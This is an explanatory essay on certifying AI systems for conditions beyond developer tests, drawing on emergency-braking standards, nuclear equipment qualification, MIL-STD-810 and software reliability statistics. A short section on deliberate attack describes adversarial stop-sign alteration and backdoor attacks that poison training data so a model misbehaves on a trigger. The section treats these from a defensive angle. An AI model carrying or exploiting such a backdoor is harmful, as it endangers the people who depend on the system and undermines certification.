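# Certifying AI Systems for Operating Conditions Beyond the Developer's Tests

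## Certification, test environments and operating conditions

A safety certificate for an AI system is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that the system meets a stated standard. It is based on tests run in a test environment, which is the data, simulator, hardware, tools and settings the developer uses to check the system before release. Operating conditions are everything about where and how buyers use the system that can affect its behavior. These can differ greatly from the test conditions, and the people who write safety standards have to decide how much of the difference a certificate should cover.

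An automatic braking system for cars might use a camera behind the windscreen and a trained model to detect pedestrians, and brake if the driver does not. Its maker might test it mostly in clear daylight, then sell it in a region where fog and snow are common and the lens is dirty for half the year.

This maker is imaginary, but real cars have had the same weakness. The Austrian and Swiss road-safety organisations KFV and BFU ran more than 200 tests of automatic emergency braking with varied weather, light, speeds and dummies. The European Transport Safety Council's summary, *New tests show AEB systems need to work better* (2021), reports that the systems worked very well on clear days, even for children who came into view only as they crossed. In rain, fog or poor light they sometimes missed people or failed to brake. Newer cars did much better than older ones, so the gap has probably narrowed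 since then, but it has not closed. On 24 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed giving large carmakers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet its braking standard, citing tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026).

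### Standards, tests and certifying bodies

A standard is an agreed document that sets out what a product must do or be. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses the example of a water pipe to distinguish two kinds. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to check a sample, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter.

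A test measures one or more of a product's characteristics by a set procedure and ends in a report. Someone still has to declare, based on the report, that the product meets the standard. If the manufacturer does this, it issues a supplier's declaration of conformity, which Carnahan and Phelps think generally suits cases where a faulty product carries little risk, or where penalties and recalls work well. If a body independent of both maker and user does it, that body issues a certificate. Another organisation can check the certifying body's competence, a process called accreditation.

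These words do not have consistent meanings in car regulation. In the United States, manufacturers "certify" their own vehicles. NHTSA issues no approvals, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains that in the European Union an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone may market it.

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes the well-established route to certifying ordinary electronics with a safety function. Under the international standard IEC 61508 or a related standard, the company identifies situations that could injure or kill someone and rates how dangerous each one is. For the most dangerous situations, it uses prescribed methods to guard against design errors. It also shows that the probability of random component faults stays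 below a permitted limit. An independent body then checks the work. AI systems had no standardised equivalent of this process when the paper was written.

During development, the maker chooses the test conditions. Even the tests behind a certificate can come from a manufacturer's in-house laboratory, which Carnahan and Phelps list alongside independent ones. For a regulated product, the regulator often sets the conditions, and the American braking standard does so in detail. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (the eCFR is the US government's online code of regulations), the pedestrian tests take place in daylight of at least 2,000 lux and in darkness of 0.2 lux or less, on a dry, even track at 0 to 40 °C. There is no rain, snow, fog or smoke, the car does not drive towards a low sun, and its sensors are clean. NHTSA (2020) makes clear that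 such conditions govern the agency's own compliance tests, while the maker must certify that the vehicle complies.

Testing in good weather is partly reasonable, because laboratories need repeatable tests and fog is hard to repeat. Crash statistics also give it some support. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that 72% of fatal rear-end crashes happen in clear conditions. But 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, which is why the agency insisted on night tests for pedestrian braking. A test programme based on the most common type of rear-end crash would have missed the conditions in which most pedestrians are killed. Neither percentage measures the risk per kilometre driven in fog, since most driving happens in clear weather.

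A maker that knows the test points in advance can build for them. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives cars star ratings, changed its tests in 2026 partly for this reason. Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems tuned to narrow configurations may score well and then do worse under small, realistic changes. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases and now covers eleven speed combinations and seven impact positions. The maker must also predict how its car will do in some further variations, and laboratories check a random selection of the predictions.

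Bad weather is harder to include in tests. The working draft of the new scheme listed rain, fog, dirt and ice, but Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) groups the frontal-collision conditions that laboratories must reproduce under speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a finished system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose in use. Suppose the specification requires a car travelling at 40 km/h to stop before hitting an adult mannequin, in daylight and with a clean lens. If the car does so in every run, verification is complete, but the runs provide no evidence that it will brake for a person in freezing fog.

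The problem here is the specification. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that is meant to be electrically safe. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, certification will not ensure that the pot is safe, however carefully the laboratory tests it.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines verification and validation somewhat differently. Both can apply to claims. Verification confirms that a claim about results already obtained is true, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. "Plausible" is weaker than "true" but probably more accurate, since no laboratory can test a system in the actual conditions of its future use.

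Machine learning makes it easier to mistake a test on the developer's data for a test under operating conditions. Developers commonly measure a model on held-out data, which they set aside from training. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes such tests from operational ones, which can expose the effects of the surroundings. It gives the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in such weather. If the held-out data comes from the same warm months as the training data, the model can score very well on it, and the test will not reveal the problem.

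### Four rules a standard could adopt

A standard could require the braking system to be safe in one of four sets of conditions, listed here from least to most strict.

| Rule | Where the system must be safe | What the maker of the braking system must show |
|---|---|---|
| Test-environment rule | In the developer's test environment | The car brakes for mannequins on the maker's own track, on dry days, with a clean lens |
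| Declared-domain rule | Throughout a set of operating conditions that the developer declares | The maker writes down, say, "day or night, visibility above 150 metres, no falling snow" and shows that the car is safe across that whole range, including its edges |
| Foreseeable-conditions rule | In all conditions that a competent developer could expect in use, intended or not | The range now takes in fog, snowfall, road salt on the glass and a sticker that an owner has put in front of the camera |
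| Harshest-conditions rule | In the most severe foreseeable conditions | The car faces dense fog, heavy snow or a nearly covered lens, and perhaps several of these together at night |

Under the test-environment rule, a failure in fog is not a breach. The American standard is similar, but the regulator chooses the conditions, which include darkness.

Engineers call the declared set in the declared-domain rule the operational design domain (ODD), and there are several methods for describing one. A maker can narrow the ODD until the system passes, but then someone has to keep the car within it, which a driver who meets a fog bank on a motorway cannot easily do. Fresz and colleagues mention a proposal for systems that keep learning after release, in which the certifier approves particular pairs of use and context and revises the list as testing continues.

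The foreseeable-conditions rule takes the choice away from the maker, so it requires a way to decide what a competent developer could expect. The maker's own documentation is a good source of evidence. In an owner's manual for an older car, Volvo warned that heavy snowfall and dense fog impair the camera, and that snow or dirt on the road may drastically reduce its ability to detect a pedestrian. It also told owners never to put decals on the windscreen in front of the lens. A company that has printed such warnings would struggle to argue that it did not expect snow or decals.

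Read literally, the foreseeable-conditions rule already includes the harshest-conditions rule, because foreseeable conditions include the worst fog anyone can foresee. In practice, the two rules would require different evidence. Under the foreseeable-conditions rule, a maker could test in fog, snow and dirt at the severities drivers commonly meet, then extrapolate to other severities. The harshest-conditions rule would require the maker to test at the extremes.

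The harshest condition for a camera may not be the one with the lowest visibility. In fog so thick that the picture is blank, the software has a fair chance of detecting that something is wrong, but in a thin haze it may mistake a pedestrian for background and raise no alarm. A pass in the thickest fog therefore would not guarantee a pass in haze. A sensible harshest-conditions rule would have to define "harshest" by the effect on the system, which takes more work to measure than visibility.

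### Full performance or safe failure

None of the four rules specifies what "safe" means when conditions are bad. A standard can require full performance, so that the car stops for a pedestrian in fog as it would on a clear day. Or it can accept safe failure, which means stopping, slowing or handing over control without harm when the system cannot do its task. For the braking system, safe failure might be a warning light that comes on early enough for the driver to slow down.

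The American standard requires full performance in the mild conditions of the test track. It also requires the system to continuously detect malfunctions, including any loss of performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and notify the driver. The track tests do not check this second requirement, because the sensors are clean and testing does not proceed while the warning light is on. The November 2026 proposal would add procedures for checking that a system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Full performance in good conditions is already difficult. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that on the current timetable manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles, and so unable to sell them.

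The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries use to approve emergency braking systems, took a middle course in its original text. The required speed reductions for pedestrians applied on dry roads in light of at least 2,000 lux. In other conditions the car could fall short of them, but the system was not to "deactivate or drastically change the control strategy". The pedestrian requirements have since become tougher, with new ones phased in from May 2024, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* records. The ban on switching off makes sense for an emergency brake, because drivers also see less in fog and most need the help then. A system that switched off as soon as mist appeared would satisfy a careless definition of safe failure but leave the pedestrian worse off.

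Whether a failure is safe therefore depends on who or what can take over. A driver with a working brake pedal can respond to a warning light, but the person in a self-driving car may respond slowly or not at all. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, requires the car to carry out a "minimum risk" manoeuvre if the person fails to take over, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

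Braking whenever the software is uncertain can also be unsafe. Land Line reports 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, sometimes to a complete stop in a travel lane.

Even if a standard accepts safe failure, the maker still has to test the car in bad weather such as fog, or in a realistic simulation of it, to see whether the warning comes on. The National Academies' panel held in 2023 that AI models cannot robustly detect when their inputs fall outside what they were trained on. If so, a standard that relies on safe failure needs evidence that both the warning and the brakes work.

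### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Operating conditions can vary naturally, as with fog, snow and dirt, or because someone changes them on purpose. The National Academies' panel cites the example of altering a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Both kinds of change can make a system fail, but certification requires different evidence for each.

How often fog occurs doesn't depend on how well the model handles it, so a developer can estimate its frequency, sample it, and calculate a failure rate. An attacker, however, searches for an input that makes the model fail and can then use it at will, even if it would be rare in ordinary traffic. A failure rate of one image in a million therefore gives little assurance if someone can print that image and show it to the system.

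Testing also reaches its limits sooner when an attacker is involved. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. The panel considers it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It recommends making such tampering difficult and monitoring for degraded performance during use.

Whether attacks count as foreseeable conditions depends on the setting. In its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense calls for evaluation in realistic conditions that include possible action by an adversary. The maker of a pedestrian-braking system could more reasonably treat attacks as a separate security matter, since few people have a motive to stop a car from detecting a pedestrian.

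### Model, application and agent

How operating conditions affect a system also depends on whether the certificate covers a model, an application or an agent. A model is the trained component alone, so conditions affect it only through its inputs. An application puts the model to a particular use. The braking system, for example, combines it with a camera, software and brakes, so a dirty lens, a worn tyre or an inattentive driver also matters. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and its conditions include the state of those tools and anything its earlier actions have changed.

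## How physical equipment is qualified for severe conditions

The harshest-conditions rule already applies to some physical equipment. In US nuclear plants, certain electrical items must keep working through the worst accident the plant's design has to allow for, even if it happens on the last day of the item's service life. The US military's standard for environmental testing, MIL-STD-810, began with fixed, very severe tests but moved in 1983 to tailoring, which means basing test conditions on those an item will probably meet in its life.

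### The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.49

A nuclear plant has several copies of its most important safety equipment, so that a random fault in one does not disable the safety function. But a burst steam pipe can disable all the copies at once by exposing them to the same heat and moisture, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2017), a draft review plan from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), states that the purpose of environmental qualification is to avoid such failures. Qualifying an item means showing that it can still perform its safety function under severe environmental stress.

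*Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*, in the eCFR, is the legal text. It dates from 1983 and applies to anyone who holds or seeks a licence to operate a reactor. Suppose a plant relies on an electric motor to close a valve inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor.

The operator first lists the equipment to be qualified. The list includes items that shut the reactor down, keep its coolant in or limit a release of radiation, and some instruments that staff need after an accident. It also includes ordinary equipment whose failure could stop a safety item from working. The NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety* (1984), a guide to applying the rule, gives the example of a sensor that switches off the emergency water supply when the water level is high. If steam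 caused a false reading, the sensor could cut off cooling water the reactor needed.

The operator then calculates the temperature and pressure around the motor, minute by minute, for the most severe design basis accident that the motor must work during or after. A design basis accident is one that designers must show the plant can withstand. A typical example is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and hot water escapes into the building as steam. The 1984 guide calls for a calculation specific to the plant. It says that the sample curves in the industry's standard are only representative, and that superheated steam followed by saturated steam may be the limiting case.

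The programme must also cover humidity and chemicals. Many plants spray the building with treated water during an accident. If a malfunction could change the mixture, the operator must assume the most severe spray that a single failure could produce. If water could cover the motor, the programme must also include submergence.

For radiation, the operator adds the dose from the motor's whole working life to the dose from the worst accident. The guide assumes a severe loss-of-coolant accident in which the fuel instantly releases all of its radioactive noble gases, half of its halogens (mainly iodine) and 1% of the other fission products.

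Ageing takes the most judgement. Before the simulated accident, the laboratory must bring the motor to the condition it would have at the end of its installed life. Nobody can wait 40 years for a test result, so laboratories heat the item in an oven. The NRC's guide accepts the Arrhenius method, which assumes that a chemical reaction degrades the material and that heat speeds the reaction up by a factor of

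exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_oven)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which depends on the material and the reaction. If E is 1.0 electronvolt, the factor between 50 °C and 120 °C is about 600, so 24 days in the oven represent 40 years in the plant. If the true value is 0.8, the factor falls to about 170, and the 24 days represent only 11 years. A small error in E can therefore leave most of the motor's life untested, and the guide requires the laboratory to justify and document the value it uses.

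Heat is only one cause of ageing. The guide acknowledges that artificial methods could not reproduce every significant kind of degradation, such as the slow diffusion of oxygen into a material or the build-up of deposits, and it also recommends inspecting installed equipment. If a laboratory cannot age an item to the end of its installed life, the operator may qualify it for a shorter life, but must then replace or refurbish it at the end of that period unless new evidence supports a longer one.

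The rule also requires the operator to consider combined effects, where two stresses together do more damage than each would alone. Finally, the operator adds margins for differences between manufactured items and for errors in the test instruments. Under the guide, equipment that must work only in the first ten hours of an accident should also last at least an hour longer than the analysis assumes, unless the operator can justify a shorter margin.

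An operator can qualify each item by any of four routes:

1. Test an identical item under identical conditions, or under similar ones with a supporting analysis.
2. Test a similar item, with a supporting analysis.
3. Rely on experience with identical or similar equipment under similar conditions, with a supporting analysis.
4. Combine analysis with partial test data that support its assumptions and conclusions.

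So even this rule does not require every item to be tested under the most extreme conditions. But the NRC called testing the principal means of qualification when it published the rule, and the third route is probably weak for the worst conditions because few plants have ever had an accident that severe.

The rule applies only in harsh environments. It defines a mild environment as one that would never become significantly more severe than it is during normal operation, including the disturbances operators expect from time to time. The NRC's review plan classifies every other environment as harsh. For mild environments, a design process and an equipment specification that account for local conditions are generally enough under the plan. Two identical motors can therefore need very different evidence if one is in containment and the other is in an office corridor.

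Safety computers usually sit in mild places such as control rooms. In *Technical Basis for Environmental Qualification of Microprocessor-Based Safety-Related Equipment*, Korsah, Hassan and colleagues (1998) examined whether the list of stresses used to qualify analog instruments was still sufficient as plants began to replace them with digital ones. They found that smoke, which nobody had considered in qualifying analog systems, can harm digital equipment, and that high temperature and high humidity together could be a significant risk. They advised against adding smoke to the qualification tests because the methods for testing it were not good enough, and relied on the existing fire rules instead. A stress may therefore be left out of the tests even after researchers have shown that it matters, because laboratories cannot yet reproduce it well.

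### MIL-STD-810 and the move to tailoring

The first edition of MIL-STD-810, in 1962, had a ten-day humidity test. Each day the chamber heated up over two hours to 71 °C at 95% relative humidity, held those conditions for six hours and cooled for sixteen. No climate on Earth combines such heat and humidity. These details come from *Treatise Helps Users Interpret and Apply MIL-STD-810* (2005), a journal article about Herbert Egbert's history of the standard. Egbert, an engineer, worked on three of its editions.

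One sentence in the 1962 text let users change the tests to match real conditions. But the text gave hardly any guidance on what each setting was for or how to choose another, and few people used the option. The 1967 edition, the first for all three services, had five humidity procedures, four of them with unrealistic requirements. In 1975 the services compromised and lowered one temperature from 71 °C to 65 °C.

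Egbert calls that a step in the right direction, but not enough. Users increasingly complained that the tests drove up costs and that manufacturers had to "design to pass the test" instead of designing for the real environment. A radio used only in the Arctic gains nothing from seals that withstand tropical heat and humidity, but the buyer still pays for them. Euro NCAP later faced the opposite form of this problem, with cars tuned to a few test points. In both cases the manufacturer designs for the test, and any difference between the test and real conditions becomes a fault in the product.

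The 1983 edition, MIL-STD-810D, was meant to remove that difference. Its section on tailoring explained how to identify the conditions an item would meet over its life and base the tests on them. In 1978 the Department of Defense had asked for more attention to "dirty battlefields", where smoke, debris and electronic emissions combine with cold, desert or tropical weather, and the working group took this as its mandate. Roger Williamson, an engineer quoted in the article, says the aim was to avoid both overtesting and undertesting, with "no arbitrary levels of temperature or other parameters".

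Tailoring proved hard for humidity. The new edition added five cycles based on natural climates, but a tropical rainy season lasts six months, so a faithful chamber test of one year in the tropics would also take six months. The group thought users would reject such a long test and, by Egbert's own account, shortened the tests arbitrarily. The shortened cycles turned out to stress equipment too little. The group also added "quick look" durations to avoid a long test of an item that had already failed, but some users ran those instead of the full test.

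The 2000 edition dropped the natural cycles and kept only an exaggerated one, a partial return to the severe test but with a different justification. An engineer from the early days of humidity testing told Egbert that many such tests are meant to simulate the effects of the environment rather than the environment itself. A chamber hotter and wetter than any jungle may be a reasonable way to bring out corrosion or a leaking seal in ten days, as long as nobody treats the result as a prediction of service life. Even this use is limited, because an exposure equivalent to a period outdoors for one item was not necessarily equivalent for another.

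Egbert explains that a test chamber can reproduce heat and moisture, but not the growth of microbes, contamination by insects and other animals, or some elements of the atmosphere. Trials in arctic, desert and tropical climates, Egbert writes, uncovered "numerous critical problems" that laboratory tests had not found. The article does not name or count these problems, so it does not show how often chamber tests miss something. Egbert recommends both laboratory tests and trials in natural climates. The 2000 edition extended its guidance to field and fleet trials, and it accepted modelling and simulation as alternatives to testing a prototype.

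The current edition of the US Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-810, *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, is MIL-STD-810H with Change 1. Published in 2022, it has 1,107 pages, up from 66 in the first edition. Its summary states that it describes a tailoring process and imposes no design or test specifications. A company that advertises a product as meeting MIL-STD-810 therefore tells buyers little unless it also names the test methods and levels it chose.

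Tailoring depends on people doing that work. Jim Bair, a retired Air Force specialist whom Egbert quotes on vibration testing, says developers wrote many specifications by copying outdated ones. A fixed test at least gives some protection when a buyer does not know or ask where the equipment will go.

The nuclear rule and the military standard both now start from an analysis of the particular item in its particular location. The nuclear operator must use the worst accident in that analysis, while the military buyer uses the conditions expected over the item's life, which might not include extremes.

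### Why the nuclear rule is workable

The nuclear rule covers a few stresses, chiefly temperature, pressure, humidity, chemicals, radiation and submergence. A laboratory can produce each of them and measure it beside the test item. It can also tell fairly easily whether the item has passed, because the job of an item such as a motor is simple to describe. The 1984 guide calls for performance checks before, during and after the test, and for continuous monitoring to catch brief faults, such as a relay contact that opens for a moment.

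For most of these stresses, engineers also know which direction is worse. A motor that works in steam at 150 °C will very probably work in steam at 120 °C, so one test near the top of the range covers most of the conditions below it. There are exceptions, such as radiation damage, which can depend on how fast the dose arrives and on whether heat comes before or after it. In 1984 the NRC's staff listed only these two effects of this kind, which is few enough for a laboratory to plan for. Software has no such short list of stresses, and engineers often don't know which direction is worse. The camera, for example, performs worse in thin haze than in dense fog.

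The accident analysis sets the upper limit. The largest loss-of-coolant accident that US rules consider is a complete break of the biggest pipe in the reactor's coolant system, with water escaping from both ends. The system holds a known quantity of water at a known temperature and pressure, so engineers can calculate how hot the building would get and how long it would stay hot. Without such a limit, "most severe" would have no definite meaning, because someone could always imagine a worse accident.

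The limit depends both on physics and on which accidents regulators decide to include, and regulators have had to revise their list. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, notes that the agency added requirements for events outside the original set, including the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. The radiation assumptions have also proved uncertain. According to the 1984 guide, a caesium-rich release of the kind suggested by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island might expose equipment that had to work for more than thirty days to higher doses than the guide's own model predicted.

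The 2026 proposal would change how the limit is set. The present rules give no criteria for choosing design basis events, and the NRC wants guidance that sorts events largely by how often they start. Rarer events would receive lighter treatment, and applicants could drop some that are not credible. This would change the definition that 50.49 uses for new applications, but not the steps or the four routes. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* traces the aim of focusing on "credible, realistic risks" to a 2025 presidential order. The NRC's chairman told reporters that he hoped to put a final version before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the agency had finalised a different rule under the same order by October.

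The industry's own international standard, IEC/IEEE's *Nuclear facilities* (2016), draws on almost 40 years of experience with qualification. It also covers "certain design extension conditions", meaning some accidents more severe than those in the design basis. The NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety* (2023) endorses the standard with some exceptions. Changing the list of accidents can thus make a harshest-conditions rule stricter or more lenient without any change to its test methods.

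### What qualification costs

Some of the cost comes from testing. A laboratory has to age a sample, irradiate it and expose it to steam and chemicals, and a plant would not install that sample afterward. The operator must also keep an auditable file for as long as the item is installed or stored for future use, which can be decades. Items with a short qualified life must be replaced on schedule, even if they still work.

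Compliance also took longer than the regulator had planned. The original deadline for existing plants was June 1982. The 1983 rule replaced it with a goal of March 1985 at the latest, and let officials extend that to November 1985 for particular items if there were problems with procurement, testing or installation. In exceptional cases, the commission could allow more time. New plants could start operating before finishing qualification if an analysis showed that this was safe.

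Older plants that had met earlier guidelines did not have to requalify their equipment under the new rule. Replacement parts did have to meet the new rule, but under its 1984 guide the NRC accepted parts that met only the earlier guidelines if no fully qualified part existed or if fitting one would require significant changes to the plant.

The total cost of qualifying equipment is hard to estimate. The NRC expects its 2026 package to save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting, but the package contains 17 measures, and the change to 50.49 is a small part of one of them.

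## How software failure differs from physical wear

The oven test for a nuclear plant's motor works because materials accumulate damage over time and heat speeds up the process. Software does not wear out this way, since a program contains the same instructions after ten years as on its first day. A laboratory therefore cannot age it, and passing a test under severe conditions does not mean what it does for a motor.

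### Wear and accelerated ageing

Copies of a physical product fail at different times, even when they come from the same factory. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the agency's statistics handbook, gives the example of a car fuel pump that a typical owner runs for 800 hours a year. About 30% of the pumps fail within five years. For most products, a graph of the failure rate against age looks like a bathtub. The rate is high at first, falls over a few weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life and rises again as materials wear out.

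Reliable components are hard to test because they rarely fail. A memory chip's failure rate is measured in parts per million per thousand hours, so a test of practical length would end with few failures or none. Engineers therefore raise the temperature, voltage or humidity until failures occur, then use the results to estimate the failure rate in normal use. According to NIST, this requires that a physical process that depends on the stress is degrading the item, and that the severe test causes the same failures as normal use, only sooner.

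Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* shows how a chip maker does the conversion. The company runs chips at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to learn how they will last at 55 °C. It assumes an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. With both temperatures in kelvin, the Arrhenius formula gives

exp[(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/328 − 1/398)] ≈ 78

Each hour in the oven represents about 78 hours of use, and the whole test represents almost nine years, which the company treats as ten. Testing a batch of 100 chips would give the equivalent of 7.8 million hours of use.

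NIST warns that each way of failing has its own acceleration factor, so the engineer has to know how the chip is likely to fail. A short, harsh test can then replace a long, mild one, because the same chemistry causes the damage in both.

### Latent faults and random inputs

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out that a software fault exists from the beginning of a system's life. The fault is latent if only certain inputs reveal it. Strictly, they say, software has no reliability at all, because it either meets its specification or doesn't. But it receives unpredictable inputs from its surroundings, and some of these lead to wrong answers, so failures occur at random times.

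Suppose the braking software from the earlier example crashes whenever two objects are at exactly the same distance from the car. The mistake is there on every journey, but a driver might go three years without triggering it. When the software finally crashes, the driver will probably think a part has worn out.

Butler and Finelli turn this into a formula. Let p be the probability that any one input leads to a failure. The program handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If K inputs arrive every hour, then n = Kt after t hours, and the probability of at least one failure is

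P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), the usual formula for electronic parts that fail at a constant rate. A chip and a program can therefore have the same failure curve for different reasons. The randomness in the chip comes from physical damage, whereas p in the program is the share of inputs that trigger a fault, weighted by how often each input occurs.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that each input is independent of the last. Pictures from a camera that takes ten a second are not independent, because fog that hides a pedestrian in one picture will usually hide the same pedestrian in the next. The two researchers note that a changing p would require even more testing.

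The amount of testing needed is already impossible for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli consider a requirement that an aircraft system fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the flight has 360,000 inputs, so p, the probability of failure per input, can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that only just met the requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

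Aviation sets such a strict target because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Correcting faults as they appear, then extrapolating the improvement, doesn't save enough time either. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 corrections, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

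Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and programmers remove them, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

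### Why several versions do not rescue the estimate

Hardware engineers get very low failure rates from ordinary parts by duplicating them. If three computers have separate boxes and power supplies, random damage will rarely disable two at once. Three copies of one program would all contain the same faults, so some designers have separate teams write different programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs.

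Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. At one input a second, the system's probability of failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸, which is far too low to confirm by testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

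In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, but versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers found the same.

Separately developed versions of a program can fail on the same inputs because their teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times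 the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

Designers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but they would face the original problem that such failures are too rare to measure by testing. If each version failed about once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. The testers might conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

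Using different versions of a program together still improves reliability somewhat. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Les Hatton, who analyzed the Knight and Leveson data and found that three voting versions were on average five to nine times as reliable as one. If the versions had failed independently, each at the average rate, the factor would have been nearly 500.

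### Severity, margins and identical copies

The motor's steam test also covers most milder conditions, but a severe test of software does not, in general, cover easier ones. Littlewood and Strigini write that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a counter on every run. The counter returns to zero after 65,535, so the program gives the right answer 65,535 times and the wrong one on the next run, which is no harder than the others. Another program they describe mishandles 29 February. A tester could run it at full load and maximum speed on any other day and see no problem.

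A severe test of software therefore gives evidence about the inputs tested, but only weak evidence about milder ones. For the same reason, software has no simple safety margin. An engineer who builds a bridge to hold three times its expected load has covered many uncertainties, including some nobody listed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works because the bridge responds smoothly to load and the engineer knows that load is the stress that matters. Programmers can leave spare memory or time, and a carmaker can have the car brake earlier than necessary, but these margins don't help if the software fails to recognise a person in the road. Even where software has something like a stress, such as the load on an operating system, Littlewood and Strigini found no clear understanding of its effects. They regard "stress testing" as more useful for finding bugs than for measuring dependability.

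Identical copies also fail together. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, an essay on accident analysis, describes a company whose database has a 20% chance of failing in any year. The company adds a backup and calculates the risk of losing both as 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This assumes the two fail independently, but the database can fail by filling its disk with log messages, and the commands that cause this may well reach the backup too. Copies of a program share their faults from the start, whereas copies of a safety item in a nuclear plant fail from a common cause only after something such as steam reaches them all.

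A carmaker that installs one version of its braking software in a million cars has a million sets of hardware but only one program. If that program cannot recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder, none of the cars can. Running many copies helps testers meet more situations, but Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, because no copy reaches its second hour. The shorter runs would miss a fault that appears only after longer running, such as the clock error in the Patriot missile system, which grew the longer the computer stayed on and so resembled wear. Identical copies have one advantage over worn parts, since a single correct repair fixes all of them.

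### Operational profiles and simulation

Because the surroundings supply the inputs, a failure rate is always relative to an operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. If situation i makes up a share qᵢ of use and the program fails in a fraction fᵢ of such cases, then

p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the braking system misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If 1% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, it misses about one in 9,000 overall. If the maker sells the same car in a place where 10% happen in fog, the identical software misses about one in 1,000, or about nine times as many.

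IEEE's overview *Software Reliability* includes "specified operating conditions" in its definition of software reliability because a result measured in one setting may not hold in another. Converting a result between settings requires the failure rate in each kind of situation, which is usually unknown. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers did not know how to describe the stress of a software environment well enough to relate one environment to another.

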